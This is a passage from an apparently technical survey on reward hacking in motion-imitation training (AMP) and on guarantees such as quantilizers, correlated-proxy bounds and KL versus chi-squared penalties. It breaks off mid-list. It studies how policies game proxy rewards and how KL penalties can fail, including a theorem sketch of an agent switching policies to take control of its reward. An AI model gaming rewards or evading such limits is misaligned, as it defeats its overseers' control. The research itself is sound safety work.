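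Two consecutive poses contain information about speed, but the difference between them is small. A joint that turns at 180 degrees per second moves only 6 degrees in a thirtieth of a second, so on that joint a roll and a held pose differ by 6 degrees. To separate them, the score would have to change steeply over a small change in the input, which AMP's gradient penalty discourages. With velocities as input, the value for that joint is 180 degrees per second in the roll and zero in the held pose.

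The rolling test also ran without the rule that ends an attempt after a fall. Peng and colleagues switched it off because rolling requires touching the ground. As a result, the character could lie on the ground until time ran out.

Missing features may not be the whole explanation, however. The recorded roll lasts 2.02 seconds, or about 60 transitions. Even if the held pose looked identical to one of them without velocities, an ideal discriminator would give it a style reward of only about 0.03, because the policy produces that transition all the time and the clip only a sixtieth of the time. Either the real discriminator failed to separate the pose from many of its neighbours in the clip, or the policy held the pose despite a low reward.

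### Getting stuck before learning the skill

When AMP's character had to imitate a front flip, it learned to shuffle forwards without falling. Its average pose error was 0.425 metres, the worst of AMP's 20 results, compared with 0.278 for motion tracking. The error varied by only about a centimetre across three training runs, so all three probably failed in much the same way.

A rough calculation shows that shuffling can earn more style reward than attempting a flip, even if the discriminator scores it badly. Early in training, almost every attempted flip ends in a fall, which ends the attempt. A flip that fails after one second earns at most 30 points of style reward. A shuffle that earns only 0.1 per step collects 60 points over a 20-second attempt, ignoring the usual discount on later rewards. Ending the attempt after a fall discourages many kinds of bad motion, but here it also discourages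 practising the flip.

Motion tracking can avoid some of these traps by also ending the attempt when the character strays too far from the reference pose. AMP cannot do this directly because it has no reference pose for each moment. Starting attempts at random points in the clip was not enough for the front flip.

Tracking also has trouble with acrobatic skills. The front flip was its worst result too, and on a sideflip its error was 0.191 metres, compared with 0.124 for AMP. ADD also failed at the sideflip. The common difficulty seems to be that the policy earns little reward for an acrobatic skill until it can do nearly all of it.

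### Copying only some of the recordings

When AMP is trained on a large and varied set of motion clips, its policies tend to imitate a small part of the set. Peng and colleagues add that the behaviours left out may have suited the task better. Because each movement can look natural, this mode collapse may go unnoticed until the character needs a skill it has dropped.

The formula for an ideal discriminator shows how much reward such a policy should lose. Suppose the recordings contain ten equally common behaviours, and the policy divides its time equally among the ones it has kept.

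| Behaviours the policy performs | Average style reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.17 |

Dropping one behaviour reduces the reward very little, but dropping nine removes most of it. In theory, then, AMP's objective doesn't favour a severe collapse. Such a collapse more likely comes from a discriminator that is far from ideal, or from a policy that has settled on a few movements and would get less reward while learning others.

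Vollenweider and colleagues write that when several sets of recordings suit the same task, an AMP policy may learn whichever style is easiest, or a hybrid of them. A hybrid can score well if the discriminator's score changes smoothly between the recorded styles. This seems to have happened with the robot mentioned earlier, which learned to walk fast with long strides when its designers wanted it to run.

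Their fix is to train a separate discriminator for each style, using labels to keep the styles apart. Li and colleagues note that such labels only confine the collapse to within each category, since the policy can still neglect some movements there. Other methods, like *ASE*, need no labels because they reward the policy for making its skills distinguishable. Still others train separate policies for groups of skills and add a network that combines them.

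### Natural moments in an unnatural sequence

AMP's discriminator scores one pair of consecutive states at a time. Vollenweider and colleagues warn that, unless the task reward calls for a specific movement, the policy may learn to oscillate between two states. If the recordings contain transitions in both directions between those states, every step of the oscillation can earn a good score, even though a person watching for a few seconds would see that something was wrong.

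The score is wrong here, and better features for each transition would not correct it. One fix is to add a task reward that oscillating cannot earn, such as a reward for travelling forward. Another is to give the discriminator more frames, but an oscillation slower than its window could still pass. The usual maximum of about eight frames covers only a quarter of a second at AMP's thirty steps per second, while AMP's walking clip lasts 1.3 seconds.

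Longer windows can also make the policy worse, as happened with the adversarial dynamics prior.

### Discriminators that learn too fast

A discriminator is saturated when it can easily recognise all of the policy's output, as it often can early in training. With the original logarithmic reward, a movement scored as 0.1% likely to be real earns 0.001, and one scored as 0.2% likely earns 0.002, even if the second movement is much better.

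AMP's least-squares version helps as long as scores stay above −1. A score of −0.9 earns a reward of about 0.10, but any score of −1 or below earns zero, so in that range the reward again doesn't distinguish better movements from worse ones. Li and colleagues consider this saturation especially troublesome on rough terrain and in handling objects, where a policy seldom finds useful behaviour by chance.

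Some later systems replace AMP's objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. This distance shrinks as the character's motion gets closer to the recordings, even while the discriminator still separates the two perfectly.

Vollenweider and colleagues found that the policy learned style poorly when the discriminator trained either too fast or too slowly relative to the policy, so slowing the discriminator down does not fully solve the problem. They used a fixed number of updates for both the policy and the discriminator, and suspected that this was not the best choice.

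Their reward formula also differs from AMP's in a way that makes bad motion more profitable. They train each discriminator with AMP's loss, but convert its score $D$ into

$$r = \log\big(1 + e^{D}\big).$$

A transition with a score of −1 earns a style reward of 0.31, about a quarter of the 1.31 for a score of +1, whereas in AMP it earns nothing. The robot can therefore collect some style reward by keeping the attempt going, however it moves.

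The gradient penalty guards against a different error, in which exaggerated versions of the recorded motions get higher scores. Peng and colleagues found that the penalty also made many skills much faster to learn.

### How common the failures are

These reports can't be used to estimate how often co-trained priors fail. Peng and colleagues write that AMP is "prone to" shuffling or mode collapse, but they don't count the affected runs. Vollenweider and colleagues warn of oscillation without reporting a measurement of it. The reports from other robots are also isolated cases, such as the humanoid that stood almost still instead of turning on the spot.

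AMP's pose errors are the closest thing to a count of these cases. They exceeded 10 centimetres on 4 of the 20 single-clip movements: the three flips and a turn by the Tyrannosaurus. Motion tracking's errors exceeded that on two. But a large error does not always mean unnatural motion, since a character can do a decent backflip that differs from the recorded one.

Published cases are probably also a biased sample. Researchers have more reason to describe a failure that shows why a new component is necessary, as with the velocity features and the separate discriminators, than one they could not fix. They also cannot report failures they did not notice.

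### Comparing scores with human judgement

Researchers have tried to measure naturalness automatically since well before AMP. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Quantifying Natural Human Motion*, Ren, Patrick and colleagues (2005) fitted statistical models to a large database of recorded movement. They modelled individual joints, limbs and the whole body separately, then combined the models to classify a motion as natural or unnatural. Modelling the parts separately should make it easier to detect one badly moving limb when the rest of the body moves normally.

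They tested the classifier on unseen recordings, hand-animated motion, edited clips, clips with added noise, and artificial transitions between clips. They compared its results with people's judgements in a user study. The purpose was to check finished motion, for example to see whether an edit had spoiled it. This is easier than supplying a reward, because nobody is searching for motions that fool the classifier.

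*Predicting perceived naturalness of human animations based on generative movement primitive models* (2019) addressed a similar question about walking. It compared movements generated by several models in a "Graphics Turing Test" to find which model scores best predicted what people expected to see.

The largest study of this kind is *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model called *MotionCritic* directly on people's choices. The researchers generated 73,040 short motions in groups of four, using the same description for all four motions in a group. Ten annotators chose the best motion in some groups and the worst in others. They could also answer that all four were good or all were bad, but did so for only 2.29% of groups.

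The researchers gave all ten annotators the same 312 questions to see how far they agreed. All ten gave the same answer on 82.37% of the questions, and any two agreed about 90% of the time. People therefore share a fairly definite idea of natural motion, at least when they judge clips of two and a half seconds after training with examples of typical faults.

The researchers trained the critic on 46,740 pairs of motions, each with a known preference, and tested it on 5,823 others. They also tested it on motions from a different generator, judged by a different person. These are the percentages of pairs on which various measures agreed with people, where guessing would give 50%:

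| Measure | Same generator | Different generator |
|---|---|---|
| *MotionCritic* | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Contact between the body and the ground | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Jerkiness | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| *PoseNDF*, a learned model of natural poses | 55.1% | 53.1% |
| *MoBERT*, an earlier learned measure of motion quality | 49.4% | 52.4% |

The result for *PoseNDF* matters most for naturalness priors. PoseNDF models the poses a human body normally takes and scores each frame by its distance from them. Its scores matched human judgments only slightly more often than chance. A motion can consist entirely of plausible poses and still float, slide or stutter. AMP's discriminator has an advantage because it also uses velocities, but the study did not test a motion discriminator of that kind, so how well its scores would match human judgments is unknown.

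The annotators agreed with each other more than the critic agreed with them, even though they had six answers to choose from and the critic had two. When the critic was wrong, its two scores were usually close, but in the worst case it scored the wrong motion 11.73 points higher, more than twice the average gap when it was right. Although such errors are rare in a random sample, an optimizer would search for them.

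Adding simpler measures did not help much. A small network that combined the critic with four hand-made measures, including jerkiness and ground contact, matched human judgments on 85.17% of pairs, compared with 84.96% for the critic alone. The hand-made measures tended to fail on the same pairs as the critic, so using several checks does not guarantee that one will catch errors another misses.

The recordings themselves can also look unnatural. Wang and colleagues showed people 120 pairs of motions, each with one recording from a standard dataset and one generated motion. People preferred the generated motion in 62.5% of pairs and the recording in 15.8%, and found the two similar in the rest. The researchers also found artefacts among the recordings with the lowest critic scores. A discriminator trained on such a dataset would learn to reward the artefacts too. Checking the recordings before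 training would fix this, and a critic that has learned from people can help with the check.

*Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports a smaller study of whether an imitation reward makes motion look better to people. In the study, 116 people watched 11 pairs of videos, each showing one policy trained with such a reward and one trained without it. For a hand clap, 94% found the imitating policy more natural.

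That policy sometimes moved jerkily when it started far from the recorded human movement. 79% preferred it even in an example with obvious jerks. Such a preference shows only that one motion looks better than another, so people can prefer a visibly faulty motion if the alternative is worse.

### Optimizing against a judge

Wang and colleagues also used their critic as a reward. They took a model that generates motions for actions such as jumping or drinking, and fine-tuned it for 800 steps to raise the critic's score. At first, the average score rose because a few motions scored very high, while the model's overall performance got worse. The researchers fixed this by capping the score at 12, roughly the highest that real recordings receive. AMP's style reward has a similar safeguard, since it falls once the discriminator's score exceeds +1.

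With the limit in place, they also measured whether the motion matched the requested action, and they tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real motion are more alike.

| Fine-tuning steps | Critic score | Match with the requested action | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 98% | 0.13 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 98% | 0.18 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 92% | 0.54 |
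| 800 | 2.73 | 88% | 0.50 |

Five new volunteers compared motions from different stages of fine-tuning and judged that quality kept improving. But they did not see the descriptions, so they could not tell whether the motions matched them. Their judgement is therefore compatible with the late decline in matching. The model was apparently producing motion that looked better but followed the description less often.

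The results are encouraging for up to 600 steps, because people preferred the new motions and the motions still matched the requested action. Wang and colleagues advise against using the critic both to train a model and to evaluate it.

*EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse problem with a reward for matching a written description. When the description asked for a person who stands up, lifts their right foot and puts it back down, an over-trained model had the person lift the foot continuously. When it asked for someone who squats, then stands up and moves forward, the model produced a person moving forward in a squat. Both motions include the most recognisable actions in the description but get their order or duration wrong.

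With the description left blank, the reward model scored a real recording above a generated motion in 48 of 50 pairs, so it had some ability to recognise natural motion. The over-fitting happened anyway, which again shows that accuracy on ordinary examples is weak evidence of how a reward model behaves under optimization.

Tan and colleagues recommend stopping training when results on separate test data stop improving, or adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In their tests, the penalty slightly increased variety but worsened the FID from 0.132 to 0.172. The original model's FID was 0.473, so staying close to it meant keeping some of its faults.

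The over-fitting did not always occur. In a user study with 100 descriptions and five raters per motion, people preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals, and the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking. They describe reward hacking as a risk of training a model after it has converged.

An optimizer can also exploit human judges directly, as when a simulated robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained policies by repeatedly showing people two short clips, asking which was better, and using a program to learn a reward from the answers. The hand fooled the judges because they saw it from only one angle, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

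The judges may have been careful and still been fooled. For other simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues told them to consider only events they actually witnessed in the clip, and on screen a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The cues gave judges information they had been missing, as velocity features did for AMP's discriminator, but judges still could not see, for example, how hard the hand was squeezing.

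## What staying close to a reference distribution guarantees

A naturalness prior can discourage gaming in practice without guaranteeing anything. A guarantee would have to limit how badly an optimizer can do on the designer's real objective, assuming only that its behaviour stays close to some trusted behaviour. Several such results exist, and they depend heavily on how one measures closeness and whose behaviour is the reference.

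### Sampling from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the simplest method in a paper presented in 2016. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score on the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. When $q = 1$, it imitates the person. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an optimizer restricted to actions the person might take.

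A quantilizer never chooses an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

In the examples from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. These bounds hold even if nobody knows how harmful each action is. If a person would do something catastrophic once in a million decisions, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of that person's actions ($q = 0.01$) would do it at most once in 10,000.

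Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score. For the limit to hold for every possible cost, no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. Within that constraint, the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring actions are made the full $1/q$ times as likely, until their probabilities add up to 1.

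*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the guarantee in terms closer to reward design. The designer's real objective is the explicit reward plus an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. If the implicit reward is never positive and the demonstrators lose at most $k$ points to it on average, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$ on average. For example, if the demonstrators lose 0.1 points on average, sampling from the top 10% of their actions loses at most 1 point on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the explicit reward by more than 1 point.

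The guarantee disappears when the implicit reward can be arbitrarily high as well as arbitrarily low. The average reward can then look acceptable because excellent actions offset terrible ones, yet the quantilizer might select mostly the terrible ones. Carey shows that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee in that case.

The guarantee also weakens when decisions are repeated. If a simulated character chose thirty actions a second and quantilized each one separately with $q = 0.5$, a particular one-second sequence could become $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans restores the limit of $1/q$, but the program then has to generate and rank them.

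Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control problems and games with deliberately flawed rewards. Ordinary optimizers gamed the reward in all three, and the quantilizers did better. But quantilization clearly outperformed plain imitation only in a hopping task, and only with $q = 0.01$. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one of the three that satisfied the theory's assumptions. The quantilizers there were neural networks trained on a few hundred recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem describes.

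### Proxies that are right on average

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose rewards. A traffic planner might reward average speed because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The proxy reward only has to track the true reward over ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0.$$

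$R$ is the true reward for a state and action, and $\tilde R$ is the proxy. $J(\pi, R)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns, with later steps discounted. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}$ averages over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over those same states and actions. So $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, measured on the base policy's behaviour. The two rewards may differ by any amount on states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. On this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

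Their Theorem 5.1 limits how much true reward the optimized policy can lose. Let $G$ be its gain in true reward over the base policy, divided by $\sigma_R$, and let $g$ be its gain in proxy reward, divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Both gains are then in standard deviations, and

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The penalty subtracted from $g$ grows with the χ² divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. The theorem applies only if the base policy visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

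In this example, a policy has raised the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations. The correlation $r$ is 0.8, so $1/r$ is 1.25 and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6.

| χ² from the base policy | Calculation | Gain in true reward is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 × (2 − 0.6 × 2) | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.25 × (2 − 0.6 × 5) | −1.25 |

In the second row, the true reward may well have risen, but the theorem no longer rules out a fall. With these numbers, the theorem guarantees an improvement only up to a χ² of about 11.

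The proof uses the fact that if a quantity has variance $v$ under the base policy, changing the policy can shift its average by at most $\sqrt{v\,\chi^2}$. Laidlaw and colleagues apply this to the proxy reward minus $r$ times the true reward, both measured in standard deviations. This difference has variance $1-r^2$, so the proxy's gain can exceed $r$ times the true gain by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, which rearranges to give the theorem.

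The same fact shows that a proxy gain of 2 requires a χ² of at least 4 from the base policy. A policy reaches this minimum if, for example, the proxy gives a bonus for one behaviour that fills 20% of the base policy's time, and the new policy does nothing else. With a poorly correlated proxy, the guarantee of improvement ends just above the minimum. It ends at χ² = 4.4 for a correlation of 0.3, compared with about 41 for a correlation of 0.95.

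To use the theorem, a designer maximizes the proxy reward minus $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Keeping the base policy unchanged makes the bound zero, so a policy that maximizes the bound cannot be worse than the base policy on true reward. This assumes the designer knows $r$, which depends on a true reward that nobody has written down. The method also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy would improve both rewards, yet the bound stays at or below zero for every policy.

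### The worst true reward that fits the correlation

Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst of them. They solve for this worst case exactly, and the result is a sharper bound. In the same notation,

$$G \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

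In the example above, the guaranteed gain at χ² = 4 rises from 1.0 to 1.6, which is also the actual gain for a policy that spends all its time on the rewarded behaviour. At χ² = 25, the bound rises from −1.25 to about −1.15. This bound is the exact worst case, so at least one true reward with a correlation of 0.8 would fall by that much.

Both bounds reach zero at the same χ², about 11.1 here, so the newer one doesn't let a designer certify any additional policies as improvements. It does give a better estimate of how good or bad a policy could be, and it leads to a different training objective. In tests on five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with this objective had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with the earlier one. They also developed a version for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets a designer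 inspect the weights that would do the most damage.

### Close actions can lead to distant states

Theorem 5.1 compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action. Much practical training compares only the actions the two policies would choose in the states the new policy reaches. That is easier to compute, but small differences in action can accumulate.

A small change in an agent's actions can greatly change how much time it spends in each state, as an example from a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues shows. The agent almost always starts in a good state and can move to a bad one but not back. The proxy reward is mistakenly higher in the bad state. Suppose the base policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step and the new policy leaves with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their choices in that state is only 0.004, but with a discount of 1% per step,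 the share of time spent in the good state falls from a half to a third. If the agent looks further ahead, an even smaller change in its actions has the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a very broad family of divergences, no penalty on the average difference between actions can guarantee that the true reward won't fall. In one of their simulations, slightly smaller doses of insulin took a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

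Much of this problem comes from averaging the KL divergence over steps. Capping the total over the whole run does limit how far the visited states can drift, but a cap tight enough to be useful over thousands of steps leaves very little freedom at each step.

When language models answer a single prompt, two models with similar answers also have similar occupancy measures, because the prompts come from a fixed set whatever the model does. When a model acts over many turns or uses tools, its earlier actions affect what it sees later, so two models can respond similarly in each situation and still have different occupancy measures.

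### Why χ² limits more than KL

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes every action it might choose 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Its χ² divergence from that distribution is 99 and its KL divergence is about 4.6 nats. Suppose a designer set one of these three values as a limit and allowed any policy that stays within it, and consider a behaviour that the base distribution produces once in a million decisions.

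| Limit on the policy | Highest frequency it allows for that behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| χ² of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL of at most 4.6 | 38% |

All three rules allow the same quantilizer, but they differ greatly in how much they let an optimizer concentrate on one rare behaviour. The KL penalty for such a behaviour grows with the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency under the optimizer to its frequency under the reference distribution, while the χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself.

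Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

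Suppose the reward model's error on an answer from the original model exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1. Suppose also that a new policy produces answers with errors above some threshold more often than the original model does, but otherwise behaves the same way.

| Error threshold | How often the new policy exceeds it | Increase in average reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
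| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The reward rises by the same amount in each row while the KL divergence falls towards zero. The answers are no better, because only the error has grown. If the increase in reward were made larger with each row, the policy could reach any reward with negligible KL divergence. The χ² divergence, however, grows from row to row. Because these errors have finite variance, a limit on χ² also limits the increase in reward, and Theorem 5.1 would still apply.

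When errors are light-tailed, a limit on KL does limit the gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and that utility is unbounded, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. They find a similar contrast between light and heavy tails when answers are picked at random from those whose reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilization. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of utility, average utility returns to that of the base policy as the threshold rises, so the benefit of selection disappears even though the limit on costs still holds.

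"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails and mostly found reward distributions close to normal. It also searched for text that one of the models would score extremely highly. By the paper's calculation, a policy that used the best such text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference distribution. A more powerful search might still find text that gives a larger gain for the same divergence.

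Independence between the proxy's error and true utility is a stronger assumption than it may appear. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is correct on average at every level of true utility, but its errors are large for mediocre answers and zero for very good or very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, so selecting for high scores does not improve true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true quality often declines under heavy optimization even though reward models seem light-tailed.

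The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with a low KL exist, but not that training will find them. A designer can also rule out this failure by capping the reward, as in most of AMP's tasks. But limits can distort the objective when extreme values matter. If a stock-trading agent's reward has both an upper and a lower limit, the agent has no reason to take account of huge gains or losses.

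### Why the guarantee does not cover AMP

AMP also uses a discriminator to compare a policy with a reference, so it might appear to inherit Theorem 5.1. One obstacle is its measure of difference. The result that Mao and colleagues proved for the least-squares loss concerns the following divergence, which the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) also derives:

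$$\int \frac{\big(p_{\text{data}}(x) - p_{\text{policy}}(x)\big)^2}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)}\,dx.$$

The least-squares divergence cannot exceed 2, because its denominator is the sum of the policy and data frequencies, and the difference between two frequencies is never larger than their sum. The ordinary χ² has no upper limit. If a policy spends 1% of its time on a movement that makes up a billionth of the recordings, that movement adds 100,000 to the ordinary χ² but only 0.01 to the least-squares version. Even a very small least-squares divergence therefore does not bound the quantity in Theorem 5.1.

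A weaker guarantee would hold if the designer knew that the true reward always lies within some fixed range. A least-squares divergence of $\delta$ could then change the average true reward by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ times that range, or 7% of the range when $\delta$ is 0.01. That might be acceptable for a gait, but it doesn't help against a rare event that would do far more harm than anything else. AMP also doesn't keep the divergence below any set value, since it only balances style against the task at a fixed weight.

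Laidlaw and colleagues also train a discriminator alongside the policy, but they use it to estimate how many times more often the policy visits a state and action than the base policy does. They then subtract a penalty proportional to that ratio from the reward. This penalty has no upper limit, whereas losing AMP's entire style reward lowers the total reward by at most the style weight.

Replacing AMP's formula with theirs would leave two other gaps. One is that AMP's discriminator receives only features of the body, so a punch earns the same style reward whatever it hits. Omitting information about what the punch hits can lower the measured divergence but never raise it, so a low value does not show that the policy is close to the reference in the sense the theorem requires. A low value would be enough only if the true reward depended only on those body features.

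The theorem also needs a base policy whose behaviour earns both rewards, so that their correlation can be calculated, but the recordings are not examples of the task. If they show someone walking around a studio with no ball to dribble or target to hit, the correlation is undefined. A designer could calculate it for a task such as moving at a set speed, but the character's body differs from the recorded person's and may force it through states that never occur in the recordings. The χ² divergence is then infinite and the theorem does not apply.

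Carey objects more broadly to rewards that add an imitation term to a task term. When actions are continuous, each individual action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so a method that picks the one action with the highest weighted sum of the two terms has no limit on its losses from the implicit reward. AMP also adds its two rewards, but it applies them to whole distributions of movement.

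### When the reference is itself a prediction

A language model trained with a KL penalty fits the theory better than AMP does, since the original model answers the same prompts as the optimized one. But the developer trusts people, and the original model is only a learned imitation of them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can defeat the penalty.

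Part of the difficulty is that KL divergence depends on direction, and that an agent can be close to an imitator of people without being close to people. Suppose people never press a certain button. An imitator trained on their behavior still gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand, because the data can't rule out a press. This is excellent imitation, with a KL divergence from people to imitator of about 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it. But the KL divergence from agent to people is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses the button.

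The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator. The imitator gives every computer program that might be generating the people's actions a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of length, then updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what people do. This is a form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical model of prediction that no real computer can run. The complexity $K$ of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.

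Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, $U$ the agent's objective, and $v$ any score below the best the agent could achieve. The theorem states that once $E$ happens, some policy has an expected score above $v$ and yet stays close to the imitator. Up to a constant factor, its KL divergence from the imitator over the entire remaining run is at most

$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \ \text{ bits},$$

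where $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far and $d$ is a small constant. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting or on how careful the people were. The proof runs as follows:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy scoring above $v$. It can be short, because it needs little more than the objective, the target score and a search procedure.
2. Take any program that the imitator considers a possible explanation of the people's behaviour. Make a second version that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then switches to the high-scoring policy.
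3. The second version is longer only by the number of bits needed to describe the switch. If that takes 20 bits, its prior weight is at least about a millionth of the original's.
4. The two versions make the same predictions until $E$ happens. No amount of earlier data can tell them apart, so their relative weights don't change.
5. When $E$ happens, roughly a millionth of the imitator's belief therefore predicts the high-scoring policy. An agent that adopts this policy pays about 20 bits of KL once, and almost nothing afterwards.

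Even a limit of 0.01 bits per action allows a total of 100 bits over 10,000 actions, five times what this switch requires.

More training data helps only slightly. Each new observation can leave fewer simple events unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. An agent could also wait for a suitable unprecedented event.

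The result is alarming only if a near-maximal score is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward by taking control of how people reward it. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian predictors, and the theorem does not show that training would find the policy it describes. In their experiment with a real model, an agent used most of its KL allowance to switch to a simple, unhelpful behaviour, but nothing catastrophic followed.

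Replacing KL with total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed objective, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A KL limit at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference remains impossible.

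A χ² limit would be much stricter than KL here. If the imitator gives the high-scoring policy a weight of one in a million and would otherwise almost never act that way, a χ² limit of 25 lets the agent follow that policy about 0.5% of the time. That may still be too often if a single occurrence would be disastrous. Theorem 5.1 would not resolve this question, because when the base policy is an imitator, the theorem only guarantees results relative to that imitator.

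### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead of the measure of distance. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data. To each action it assigns the lowest probability that any of them does, and it asks a person for help with whatever probability is left over. With two plausible models and three possible actions, the calculation looks like this:

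| | Wait | Walk | Press the button | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If the correct model of the people is somewhere in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely they are to take an action. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a limit on the first is also a limit on the second. If the people would never press the button, an agent with a finite KL from this imitator never presses it either. The trick from the proof no longer works, because the imitator gives the strange behaviour a low probability if even one plausible model does.

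To be confident that the set contains the correct model, the designer has to keep every model whose weight is above a threshold smaller than the correct model's prior weight. A faithful model of a human would presumably be a very long program with a tiny prior weight, so the set would be vast, and its members would disagree about a great deal at first.

The imitator therefore needs people on hand. An earlier theorem by Cohen and other colleagues shows that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time. The probability must therefore fall towards zero, but the requests need not end. For instance, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. An agent that uses the imitator as a reference and steers into unfamiliar situations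 might ask more often.

Nobody yet knows how to compute even a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse using it where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible explanations. They also expect the method to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent that must avoid anything people might never do will miss some excellent strategies that nobody has tried.

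## Experiments with simulators, language models, music and images

Researchers have also tried to keep policies close to trusted behaviour in tasks that don't involve moving a body, such as managing traffic, dosing insulin, writing text, accompanying a melody and generating pictures. In some of these tasks, unlike in most of the robot experiments, the researchers specified both the flawed reward and the true one, so they could measure how much damage gaming did.

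### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

*Correlated Proxies* tests its theorem about χ² divergence on five tasks. In each one, the policy trains on a proxy reward and never receives the true reward.

- Traffic: a few self-driving cars share a highway with simulated human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is short commutes.
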